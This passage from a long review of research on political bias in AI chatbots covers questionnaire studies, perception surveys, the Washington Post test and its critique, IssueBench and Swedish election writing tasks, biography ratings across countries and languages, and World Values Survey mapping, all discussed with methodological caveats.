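Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found a different problem. They gave four small models with openly released weights further training (*fine-tuning*) on eight sets of text. Four sets were political, and the other four were politically neutral controls, one for each of four tasks such as summarising and answering questions. If the test measures political views, only the political text should change the scores.

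Both political and neutral text changed the models' scores. Across the 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 and political text in 13. Each kind of text significantly changed the economic score in 11. Some of these changes may still be small. Because neutral text can also change the scores, a different score after a company retrains its chatbot doesn't by itself show that the company changed anything political.

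The most thorough check on whether scores are stable is *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which gave the Political Compass to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. It used 300 set-ups that varied the language, the instructions and the order of the options, among other things. Switching between 14 languages often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The larger models from both companies still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average across all the set-ups.

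The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, apparently because it answered at random rather than because it was moderate. Half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as chance would produce, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma. This may help to explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on German political statements and found that all of them leaned left, with an average bias score of 9% for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 22% for the largest. Peng and colleagues found no effect of size. If small models answer partly at random, larger ones can look more left-wing simply because they answer more consistently.

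The 2026 study also tested the models with instructions to answer as centrists. For the largest Gemma, the share of "strongly" worded economic answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. A developer that tells its model to be moderate might likewise get milder answers without changing their political direction much.

### Why the direction still counts as evidence

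Röttger and colleagues compared the test to a spinning arrow, but Rozado replies that its results are stable. Scores for the models he tested typically varied by only about 8% between runs, even though he randomly changed the text around each question. Random answers land near the centre on his tests, so noise alone wouldn't produce a left lean. Two models that he had trained to be partisan also scored on the correct sides. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement between his tests as a reason to keep using the Political Compass. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support him, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

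His reply is more convincing for economics than for social issues. According to the reconstructed formula, a model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score zero on the economic axis but land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, slightly further than the average social score in Rozado's study. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing could therefore explain some of the social results but would have little effect on the economic ones.

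The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 models, but the 264 results aren't independent, because the models learned from overlapping text and the tests all force a choice between set answers. The Danish and German studies broaden the evidence by using other countries' political questions, and Rozado's measures of longer text broaden it by not forcing a choice. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people use them, and the later IssueBench does this with ordinary writing requests.

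These studies make it likely that chatbots from most developers lean left on average when they have to choose an answer, with exceptions such as the Gemma 2 models. The studies don't establish how large the lean is, because Rozado's −3.69, the German study's percentages and Peng and colleagues' 0.23 are on unrelated scales, and the zero point of the Political Compass isn't the average view of any country's voters.

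Questionnaires given to finished chatbots also can't show where the lean came from. Rozado says he can't tell from his results whether pretraining or later training caused it, and he warns against treating them as proof that companies acted deliberately. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers' approaches to post-training and their institutional settings influence the lean more than a model's size or openness. But they inferred this by elimination, after finding that size and openness didn't predict a model's lean, and they didn't measure how any developer did its post-training.

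## Tests of ordinary answers and writing tasks

Most people who use a chatbot for politics ask it a question or request an essay, a speech or a social media post, without giving it a list of answers to pick from. Several recent tests use prompts of this kind, so the model can take a side, present several views or decline.

### How slanted the answers look to Americans

Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgements of the answers, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They compared answers from different models without seeing the models' names, and rated whether the answers were slanted and in which direction.

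Answers to the death penalty question show what people reacted to. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from an Alibaba model that participants saw as left-leaning. It argued that abolishing the penalty promotes fairness and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that participants rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

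On 18 of the 30 questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one, so partisan grievance can't fully explain the result. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI's models had the second strongest, although the company advertises unbiased output. Harrison writes that the averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but also that Republicans saw a slant from all eight companies and Democrats from seven. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the calculations differed.

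The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. All the major models except Gemini again looked left-leaning, and this time Grok looked the most left-leaning. Any changes xAI had made to Grok by then hadn't made its answers look conservative, or even neutral, to the public. The researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they were assessing how users perceive a model's default slant, not what motivates AI companies, so their results don't show which companies had tried to remove a slant.

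Telling the models to be neutral reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people said they were more likely to trust them. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted highest for quality, above answers slanted towards their own side.

At least part of the perceived slant therefore comes from how a model presents an issue by default. Instructions may still leave the underlying lean in place, as happened when researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist.

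Public ratings can also be used to check AI graders. Hall reports that when models rate each other's answers for slant, their ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He uses this to criticise the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI graded with their own models.

### Thirty words from each of six models

For its test of June 2026, the Washington Post reused the researchers' questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that the newspaper sent them through the companies' programming interfaces with a system prompt of its own. The prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and ruled out the first person and a title for "the essay". Westwood and Hall had used the same prompt, but with a longer limit. A reporter then looked for phrases supporting a left-leaning or right-leaning position in each answer. Mediaite's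 *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full results:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

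Each row describes 30 answers. Grok gave 12 left-only answers (40%) and 10 right-only ones (33%), so the claim that even Grok leans left rests on a difference of two answers. Gemini's difference is also two, from two left-only answers and no right-only ones. Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share would therefore give Grok and Gemini the same score, just left of centre, although Grok took a side in 22 answers and Gemini in only two.

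The Post also asked every question five times and had one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b, sort the replies. Its sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. The shares stayed fairly stable across runs, so random variation is not the main worry.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, so it was the only model counted as balanced on that question. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could lose marks for answering correctly.

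Gab, a right-wing social media site, says that it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Yet half of Arya's 30 answers were purely left-leaning, and only one was purely right-leaning. In that description, Gab doesn't say whether it trained its own model, retrained someone else's or only wrote a system prompt, and it didn't respond to the Post's request for comment.

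If Gab had retrained a model heavily on conservative text and still got this result, the shared lean would look very hard to remove. If Arya's conservatism comes mostly from a system prompt in Gab's own app, the Post may have tested the model without that prompt. On the available evidence, Arya shows that a developer can advertise a political direction without its model's answers matching it in every setting, but not how hard Gab tried to make them match.

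### What the word limit did

Thirty words leave little room for two sides of an argument. For *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic of the Post's test repeated it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and relaxed its conditions one at a time. With the Post's own prompt, the critic got similar results to the newspaper, including 38.0% left-only answers from Claude. The left-only shares then fell at every step:

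| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That is a sensible definition of a live dispute, but it changes the set of questions, so the drop from 34.0% to 15.8% doesn't reflect any difference in how GPT-5.5 answers a given question. The two rows above it use the same questions as the Post, so their results do reflect such differences.

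The critic also tested the prompt's other sentences by removing each one on its own. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side. The difference was within the margin of error, so this is only a guess. If it's right, the survey by Westwood and his colleagues has the same problem, because it used the same sentence.

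GPT-5.5 gave more left-only answers than Claude under all four conditions, so that difference seems fairly robust, although its size varied with the conditions. The critic didn't retest Grok, DeepSeek, Gemini or Arya, so it's unclear whether the rest of the Post's ranking is as robust.

Many answers that gave right-leaning arguments real consideration still favored the left. The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again for any preference between the sides. With the fringe questions removed, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. For Claude, 29.5% showed a left preference, and all of those gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. The scorers were models from OpenAI and Anthropic and could share a slant, although the critic also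 checked samples by hand.

The share of one-sided answers therefore measures which arguments appear, or *coverage*, while the second scoring measures something closer to lean. A tight word limit makes coverage look like lean, because a model with room for only one argument will tend to give the one that fits its lean.

The finding that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers are one-sided is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI's figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which isn't political, but that doesn't easily explain the whole difference. If 80% of answers to contested political questions were biased, those answers could make up at most one in 8,000 responses without pushing the total past 0.01%. At the critic's rate of 15.8%, they could make up about one in 1,600, which is easier to believe.

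The rest of the gap probably comes from how the tests worked. OpenAI sampled real ChatGPT conversations in 2025, with the chatbot's normal instructions and answer lengths. The Post tested a later model through the programming interface, using a prompt that encouraged short, one-sided answers. OpenAI told the newspaper that it couldn't reproduce the findings. The two figures are compatible, but neither is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT gives a one-sided answer when someone asks about a live political dispute.

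### Writing tasks taken from real requests

People use chatbots to write text as well as to answer questions, and a slant in that text can reach readers who have never used a chatbot. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* test from real user requests. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of conversations, used filters and a classifier to find 32,100 that touched on politics, and clustered these to identify 212 issues, from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

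They then took the messages that asked for help with writing and had four graduate students remove the issue and any slanted wording, but keep everything else, including the spelling mistakes. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), so the full set has 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their own tests.

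An AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each answer into one of six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 500 answers. When the judge erred, it usually confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition. Its results are therefore more reliable on which side an answer favored than on how strongly it did so.

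The eight models date from 2024 and come from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families. With neutral prompts, each model gave one category of answer at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favourable towards gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. When the prompt asked for a particular side, models usually supplied it, though they often mentioned the other side too. They complied less readily when the request went against their default. The more one-sidedly GPT-4o-mini praised something under neutral prompts, the less often it would write a wholly negative text about it on request.

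The families' defaults were very similar. Röttger and colleagues scored the difference between two models' answers from 0 (identical proportions in every category) to 1 (no overlap). The most dissimilar pair of models averaged 0.02 across all 212 issues.

The clearest difference between developers barely shows in that average. The models disagreed most about China's internet restrictions and its political system. Alibaba's Qwen was often neutral on the restrictions, while the other models were critical, and mostly wrote favourably about the political system. The test didn't include Grok, so the models' similarity on other issues is weak evidence about developers that try to change their models' views on American politics.

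For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on iSideWith. They scored both from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support). On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. That difference is large, although the voters were volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

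The models didn't always match Democratic voters, though. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the four largest models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. On ten of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters, usually in the progressive direction. The researchers suggest that training a model to encourage fairness and kindness might lead it to support same-sex marriage, which is close to Hagendorff's objection. They stress that their data can't confirm this or rule it out.

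### Six models before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026 and tested six models, including Grok. They took 97 policy propositions from three popular Swedish quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They also translated 77 of IssueBench's templates into Swedish, such as policy briefs, speeches and letters to the editor. With three framings, this came to 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 responses in total. About 1.3% of the responses were blank, most of them from DeepSeek.

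The scoring is easiest to follow in the researchers' own example, the proposition that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. An answer that argues only for the proposition scores +2, one mostly for it +1, a balanced one 0, one mostly against it −1, and one only against it −2. Refusals don't count. These are Grok 4.3's answers to the 77 neutral prompts:

| Category | Answers | Points each | Total |
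|---|---|---|---|
| Only for | 11 | +2 | +22 |
| Mostly for | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Balanced | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly against | 17 | −1 | −17 |
| Only against | 20 | −2 | −40 |
| Refusal | 3 | none | none |

Grok's total of −34, divided by the 74 answers that took a position or gave a balanced view, gives a score of −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827. Grok's score is a mild average of very different texts, since 12 of its answers supported a third legal gender and 37 opposed it. Which side it argued depended heavily on the kind of text a Swedish user requested.

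Bruinsma and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores across the 107 propositions, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. Grok's average correlation with the others was 0.627, while the other models' averages ranged from 0.773 for OpenAI's model to 0.823 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including Grok lowered those averages. Without it, the other five models (the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, the French Mistral Large and three American models) had an average correlation with one another of about 0.85. DeepSeek's scores were therefore similar in pattern to those of the Western models, but none of the propositions concerns China, so the test couldn't have detected a difference like Qwen's.

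OpenAI's model also stood out for being mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions, compared with nine for Grok. Its scores were therefore often far from the other models' scores, even though it ranked the propositions in much the same order. In the Post's test, an OpenAI model gave the most one-sided answers. The Swedish researchers used a different OpenAI model and allowed far longer texts, and the difference in results is another reason not to treat the Post's 80% as a general description of ChatGPT.

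Grok's largest departures were on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.216 | −0.034 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.922 | +0.789 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.547 | +0.678 |
| Make immigrants meet requirements for welfare | +1.571 | +0.706 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.364 | +0.537 |
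| Deport foreigners immediately, even for minor offences | +1.427 | +0.631 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.400 | +0.625 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.067 | +0.358 |

In the right-hand column, the other five models on average supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act, imprisoning children and deporting people for minor offences. This odd mix is probably due to the wording of the prompts. IssueBench's neutral prompts only name a topic, while the Swedish ones state a proposal, and some are close to requests for a supporting argument. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model was mostly against any of the 107 propositions when the prompt was neutral.

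A positive score is therefore poor evidence that a model favours a policy. Comparisons between models are more informative because every model received the same wording, but they still need careful interpretation. Grok wrote purely supportive texts more often than any other model, and on 50 propositions most of its texts were purely supportive. It also supported every proposition in the table more strongly than the other models did, and a general tendency to go along with the prompt could explain some of that.

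A general tendency to agree more can't explain Grok's move towards opposing a third legal gender, which the other models supported. Agreeing more with every proposition to the same degree also wouldn't lower Grok's correlation with the other models, because the propositions would stay in the same order. The conservative shift on these issues looks real, though its exact size is uncertain. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show what at xAI caused the shift.

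The size is also uncertain because another AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified all the answers. The researchers had prepared a sample of 540 for two people to code independently, but that work was unfinished when they released the paper. Röttger and colleagues' validation is only partly reassuring, since it covered a different judge and answers in English. Classification errors would do little harm to the comparisons if they affected every model equally, but would distort them if they were more common for Grok's style of writing.

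The researchers also measured how far each model's scores were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on the 97 propositions from the quizzes. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. Of the six models, it was also the furthest from the Left Party, at 1.92, and the closest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats, at 1.57.

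However, the differences between parties are too small to show that any single model favours a particular party. Eight parties make 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, one or two pairs would be expected to look different by chance. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, no difference remained statistically significant.

The scoring method makes the distances even harder to interpret. The quizzes record every party position as ±1 or ±2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, which would put it between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the party with the most positions at ±1. All the distances in the study fall in that range. The Social Democrats might be closest to the models partly because the quizzes recorded their views as less emphatic, even if no model preferred their policies.

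## How models from different countries describe political figures and states

Questions about foreign leaders and states can reveal differences that the Swedish propositions could not, because those propositions left out China. The largest such test is by Buyl and colleagues, who claim in their title that language models reflect the ideology of their creators.

### From a name to a score

Buyl and colleagues started with Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people born after 1850 who lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They then scored each person's popularity:

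popularity = ln(language editions) + ln(page views outside English) − ln(variation in views over time)

The more political a person's occupation, the lower the score they needed to be included. The final set of 3,991 people included all 234 activists, political scientists and diplomats, regardless of score. The rest were 2,137 politicians and military figures, 533 people in jobs such as judge or economist, and 1,087 very famous people from other fields.

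The researchers gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description as something "someone" had written and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In pilot tests, models often refused when asked for a moral evaluation, and refused less when asked to judge text presented as someone else's. The description is close to what an ordinary user would get, and the forced choice comes only afterwards.

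The ratings were converted to numbers from 0 to 1. Each depends on both how a model describes a person and how it rates its own description, so a flattering biography that the model rates "neutral" scores 0.5. Using one model to judge every description would have avoided this, but that model's politics would have affected all the results.

To find patterns across thousands of people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign ideological tags. They adapted the 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify party programmes. Support for the European Union and opposition to it are separate tags, for example. A model's score for a tag is the average rating it gave to people with that tag. Nobody systematically checked GPT-4's tags, and the researchers concede that relying on English summaries may have introduced a Western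 slant.

The study tested the 19 models in late 2024, each in the languages it officially supported, and kept 257,417 of 307,307 responses. Most of the discarded responses were refusals or contained descriptions that didn't match Wikipedia. Discarding them removes invented biographies, but it can also remove evidence of censorship. YandexGPT, a Russian model, answered a question about Hunter Biden with a link to a search page, and Sberbank's GigaChat changed the subject when asked to rate a text about Alexei Navalny. The study may understate political differences because it leaves out refusals and evasive answers.

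### Differences between regions and between companies

Western models were relatively positive about people tagged with equality, minority groups and human rights. Chinese models were especially critical of people tagged as opponents of the Chinese state. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differed most from the rest and were relatively negative about people tagged with equality and human rights.

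These scores are relative, because the researchers subtracted each tag's average across regions. Suppose Western, Chinese and Russian models all gave supporters of equality 0.70, and Arab models gave them 0.50. The average is 0.65, so the first three groups would each show +0.05 and the Arab group −0.15. Western models would appear to favour equality, even though Chinese and Russian models gave its supporters the same score.

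The study's first preprint, from October 2024, made a narrower comparison that is easier to interpret. It covered 17 models' descriptions of 4,339 people, in English and Chinese only. Buyl and colleagues compared Western with non-Western models using English prompts for both. Western models were still more positive about supporters of human rights and multiculturalism and about critics of China. Non-Western models were more positive about people tagged with centralisation, state control of the economy, and support for Russia or the Soviet Union. The non-Western group had only five entries, from three companies, and two of the entries were the same Emirati model with and without a system prompt.

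The journal version, published in January 2026, covers a wider range of models and all six languages. But it averages each region's results over whichever languages that region's models support. The Russian models answered only in English and Russian, while several Western ones also answered in French and Spanish, so the differences between regions are partly due to language.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini described people associated with inclusion and sustainability more favourably, while xAI's Grok 1.5 favoured people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. This fits the two companies' reputations, but Buyl and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic don't share xAI's stated aims, and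 in several other tests OpenAI's models have been among the most left-leaning. A model's position in this study is therefore weak evidence of what its developer wanted.

Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. Of the Chinese models, these two also differed the most in how much they favoured the United States and Europe over China and Russia. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that Baidu was building for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. Chinese content rules alone can't easily explain a difference between two large Chinese companies.

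Tijl De Bie, who led the research group, said these differences "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but he thought they could matter because so many people use these systems (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Do models favour their own leaders?

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six leaders in March 2025. The ratings ran from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) and covered the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They also asked for ratings of countries, territories and the United Nations.

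All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively. DeepSeek still rated Macron above Xi and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among places, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

Whether DeepSeek favours China depends on the comparison. It rated Xi average or low relative to other leaders, but significantly higher than the other models rated him. It also rated Putin, China and Russia higher than the Western models did. A plausible explanation is that all four models learned a similar ranking from largely Western text, and something specific to DeepSeek raised some of its ratings.

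The other models showed little bias toward their developer's country or their owner's views. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok described Zelenskyy very positively, although Elon Musk was publicly critical of him at the time.

Chang and colleagues collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses per model, so even small differences between models could be statistically significant. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese model, and repeated answers from one model can only show how consistent it is. They can't show what Chinese models have in common.

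The second part of the study tested whether favourable views make a model more likely to accept false claims. The researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then asked how far they agreed with a flattering and a damaging claim about that leader. For Putin, the flattering claim was that he rides bears, and the damaging one was that he ordered the destruction of all COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles. The researchers then measured how much agreement changed with each step in favourability.

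Both models agreed much more with flattering claims about a leader as the view they were told to hold became more favourable. Agreement with damaging claims should have risen as the view became less favourable, but in GPT-4o it did so only weakly. DeepSeek showed the expected pattern strongly for most leaders, but it disagreed with damaging claims about Xi and Macron whatever view it had been told to hold. Chang and colleagues conclude that safeguards against toxic content block attacks more readily than praise, so flattering propaganda could get through more easily.

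That is plausible, but the experiment used only one damaging and one flattering claim per leader, so it is hard to separate the effect of tone from that of content. The damaging claim about Macron was that his wife is transgender, which a model might reject because of its training on gender. The flattering claim about Xi was that Putin knelt before him, which is also unflattering to Putin. The models were also told to role-play the favourable views, so the experiment shows that an instructed attitude affects agreement with false claims, but not that DeepSeek's higher default rating of Xi has the same effect.

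DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning gives a more direct hint that the developer influenced the model's answers. When asked to rate Xi, the model wrote that it should avoid commenting on domestic policies, and its answer then included "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues treat the reasoning as evidence of an explicit restriction. The company may well have trained the model to follow one, but the model could also have learned the official phrasing from state media in its training text.

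### The same model in another language

In the first preprint by Buyl and colleagues, 15 models answered in both English and Chinese. Fourteen of them gave responses that were more favourable to supply-side economics and less favourable to China's critics when prompted in Chinese. Across the models, the Hong Kong democracy campaigners Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law scored higher in English, while Deng Xiaoping and the former premier Li Peng scored higher in Chinese. Some results had no obvious explanation, such as the higher score in English for Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's secret police.

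A likely cause of these shifts is that people writing in Chinese and in English describe these figures differently, and the model draws more on text in the prompt's language. A difference between Chinese and American companies can't explain the shifts, because the model is the same in both languages.

The journal version shows similar patterns across six languages. Russian prompts, for example, produced more criticism of the West. But the average for each language covers a different set of models. According to the languages listed for each model, four of the nine models that answered in Chinese came from Chinese developers, compared with one of the eleven that answered in French. (Those lists add up to 68 combinations of model and language, although the paper reports 77.) Some of the apparent effect of Chinese prompts therefore comes from the larger share of Chinese models.

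Chang and colleagues tested the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American model GPT-4o in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and its rating of Xi stood out most in simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings varied across the languages in much the same way, although it rated Xi much lower.

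Bladon and Bent, who compared base models with the chatbots made from them, also found language effects, though less consistent ones. With Chinese prompts, five of their seven chatbots moved towards China's side in disputes between countries. Qwen moved the other way, from odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour to about 7 to 1. All seven base models moved towards China, at least slightly, and the chatbots' shifts weren't reliably larger. This suggests that part of the effect of Chinese prompts comes from pretraining. The translations could also contribute, since the researchers had Claude write them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

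Mistral's chatbot sided against France at odds of about 4 to 1 in English, but slightly favoured it in French. The size of this difference is doubtful because the two permitted answers had a combined probability of only 9% in English, compared with 60% in French.

### Do models reflect what their creators intended?

The study's abstract has become more cautious since 2024, though its title hasn't changed. The first version said the results "show" that a model's stance often reflects its creators' worldview, while the journal version says they "suggest" it. The journal version adds that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that these influences are hard to separate.

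A link between region and stance could therefore arise without any political aim, for example if a Chinese company included a great deal of Chinese text simply because its customers write in Chinese. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could still cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model in several languages | Model and developer | Text learned in each language, translation |
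| Several models in one language | Prompt | Training text, post-training, law, staff, model size |
| Several developers in one country | National law, and the prompt's language | Each company's data, aims and methods |
| A base model and its chatbot | Pretraining text and developer | Anything in post-training, deliberate or not |

Comparisons are most likely to exaggerate the developer's influence when models from different countries also answer in different languages. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. Relative to each other, the American models were most favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were most favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These results may reflect what users in the two countries see, but they don't separate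 the developer's influence from that of the language.

Bladon and Bent's results suggest that developers don't intend every shift in their chatbots' views of countries. All three Western chatbots they tested, from Meta, Google and Mistral, became less favorable to China during post-training. None of these companies is known to have wanted that, and the researchers point out that training for other goals, such as harmlessness, can change a model's views of countries as a side effect. Among the four Chinese developers, only Alibaba ended up with a clearly pro-China chatbot, and 01.AI's model became slightly less favorable to China.

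Qwen's preference for China seems to be more than a memory of particular events, because it also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one called Bretherland. On one version of the question, an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference for China from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When the model explained its reasoning before choosing, it picked China's side about as often as the other side, although the underlying odds still favoured China by about 2 to 1. The 18-to-1 figure therefore shouldn't be taken to describe Qwen's ordinary answers.

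Neither Bladon and Bent nor Chang and colleagues repeated the biography test, but their studies support parts of its conclusion. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) add evidence from historical events in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They gave models neutral descriptions of events alongside conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts, and found that models favoured particular countries' versions. Simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

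To show intention, a study also needs evidence of what the developer was trying to do. The biography test has such evidence for one model, Teuken, a German model that its makers explicitly designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. In French and Spanish, Teuken was an outlier on the progressive, pluralist side, which fits that aim. But it also gave "very negative" ratings unusually often, so its position could partly reflect how it used the scale.

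## Cultural values compared with national surveys

Pollsters have asked people in more than a hundred countries about God, abortion, authority and trust. Researchers can use this data to check whether a Chinese, Indian or French chatbot answers like people in its developer's country.

### A map made from ten questions

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey in 1981. He and Christian Welzel later used ten of its questions to draw a two-axis map of countries. The horizontal axis runs from *survival* values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to *self-expression* values on the right, which stress personal freedom and tolerance. People score higher on self-expression if they are happy, trust others, sign petitions, accept homosexuality and rank free speech above order and stable prices. The vertical axis runs from *traditional* values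 at the bottom to *secular* values at the top. People score as more secular if God matters little to them, they accept abortion, and they would rather teach children independence than obedience and faith. They score as more traditional if they are proud of their country and want more respect for authority.

To place a chatbot on the map, researchers put the ten questions to it and treat it as one more respondent. Take an invented case. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), people's average answer about homosexuality is 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the chatbot answers 9. Its standardised answer is (9 − 4) / 2.5 = +2. The researchers do this for all ten answers, multiply each by a weight for each axis, and add them up. The weights come from a statistical analysis of the human answers. If the sums are 1.2 and 0.5, the standard rescaling gives the chatbot's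 position:

horizontal = 1.81 × 1.2 + 0.38 = 2.55

vertical = 1.61 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.80

If a country's respondents average −0.45 on the horizontal axis and −0.80 on the vertical axis, the chatbot is 3.00 units to the right of that country and 1.60 above it, a distance of √(3.00² + 1.60²) = 3.40.

The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two respondents at the same point can still disagree on many questions. A country's position is also an average over people who disagree, which pulls it towards the middle, whereas a chatbot often gives the same extreme answer every time.

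### The first comparisons

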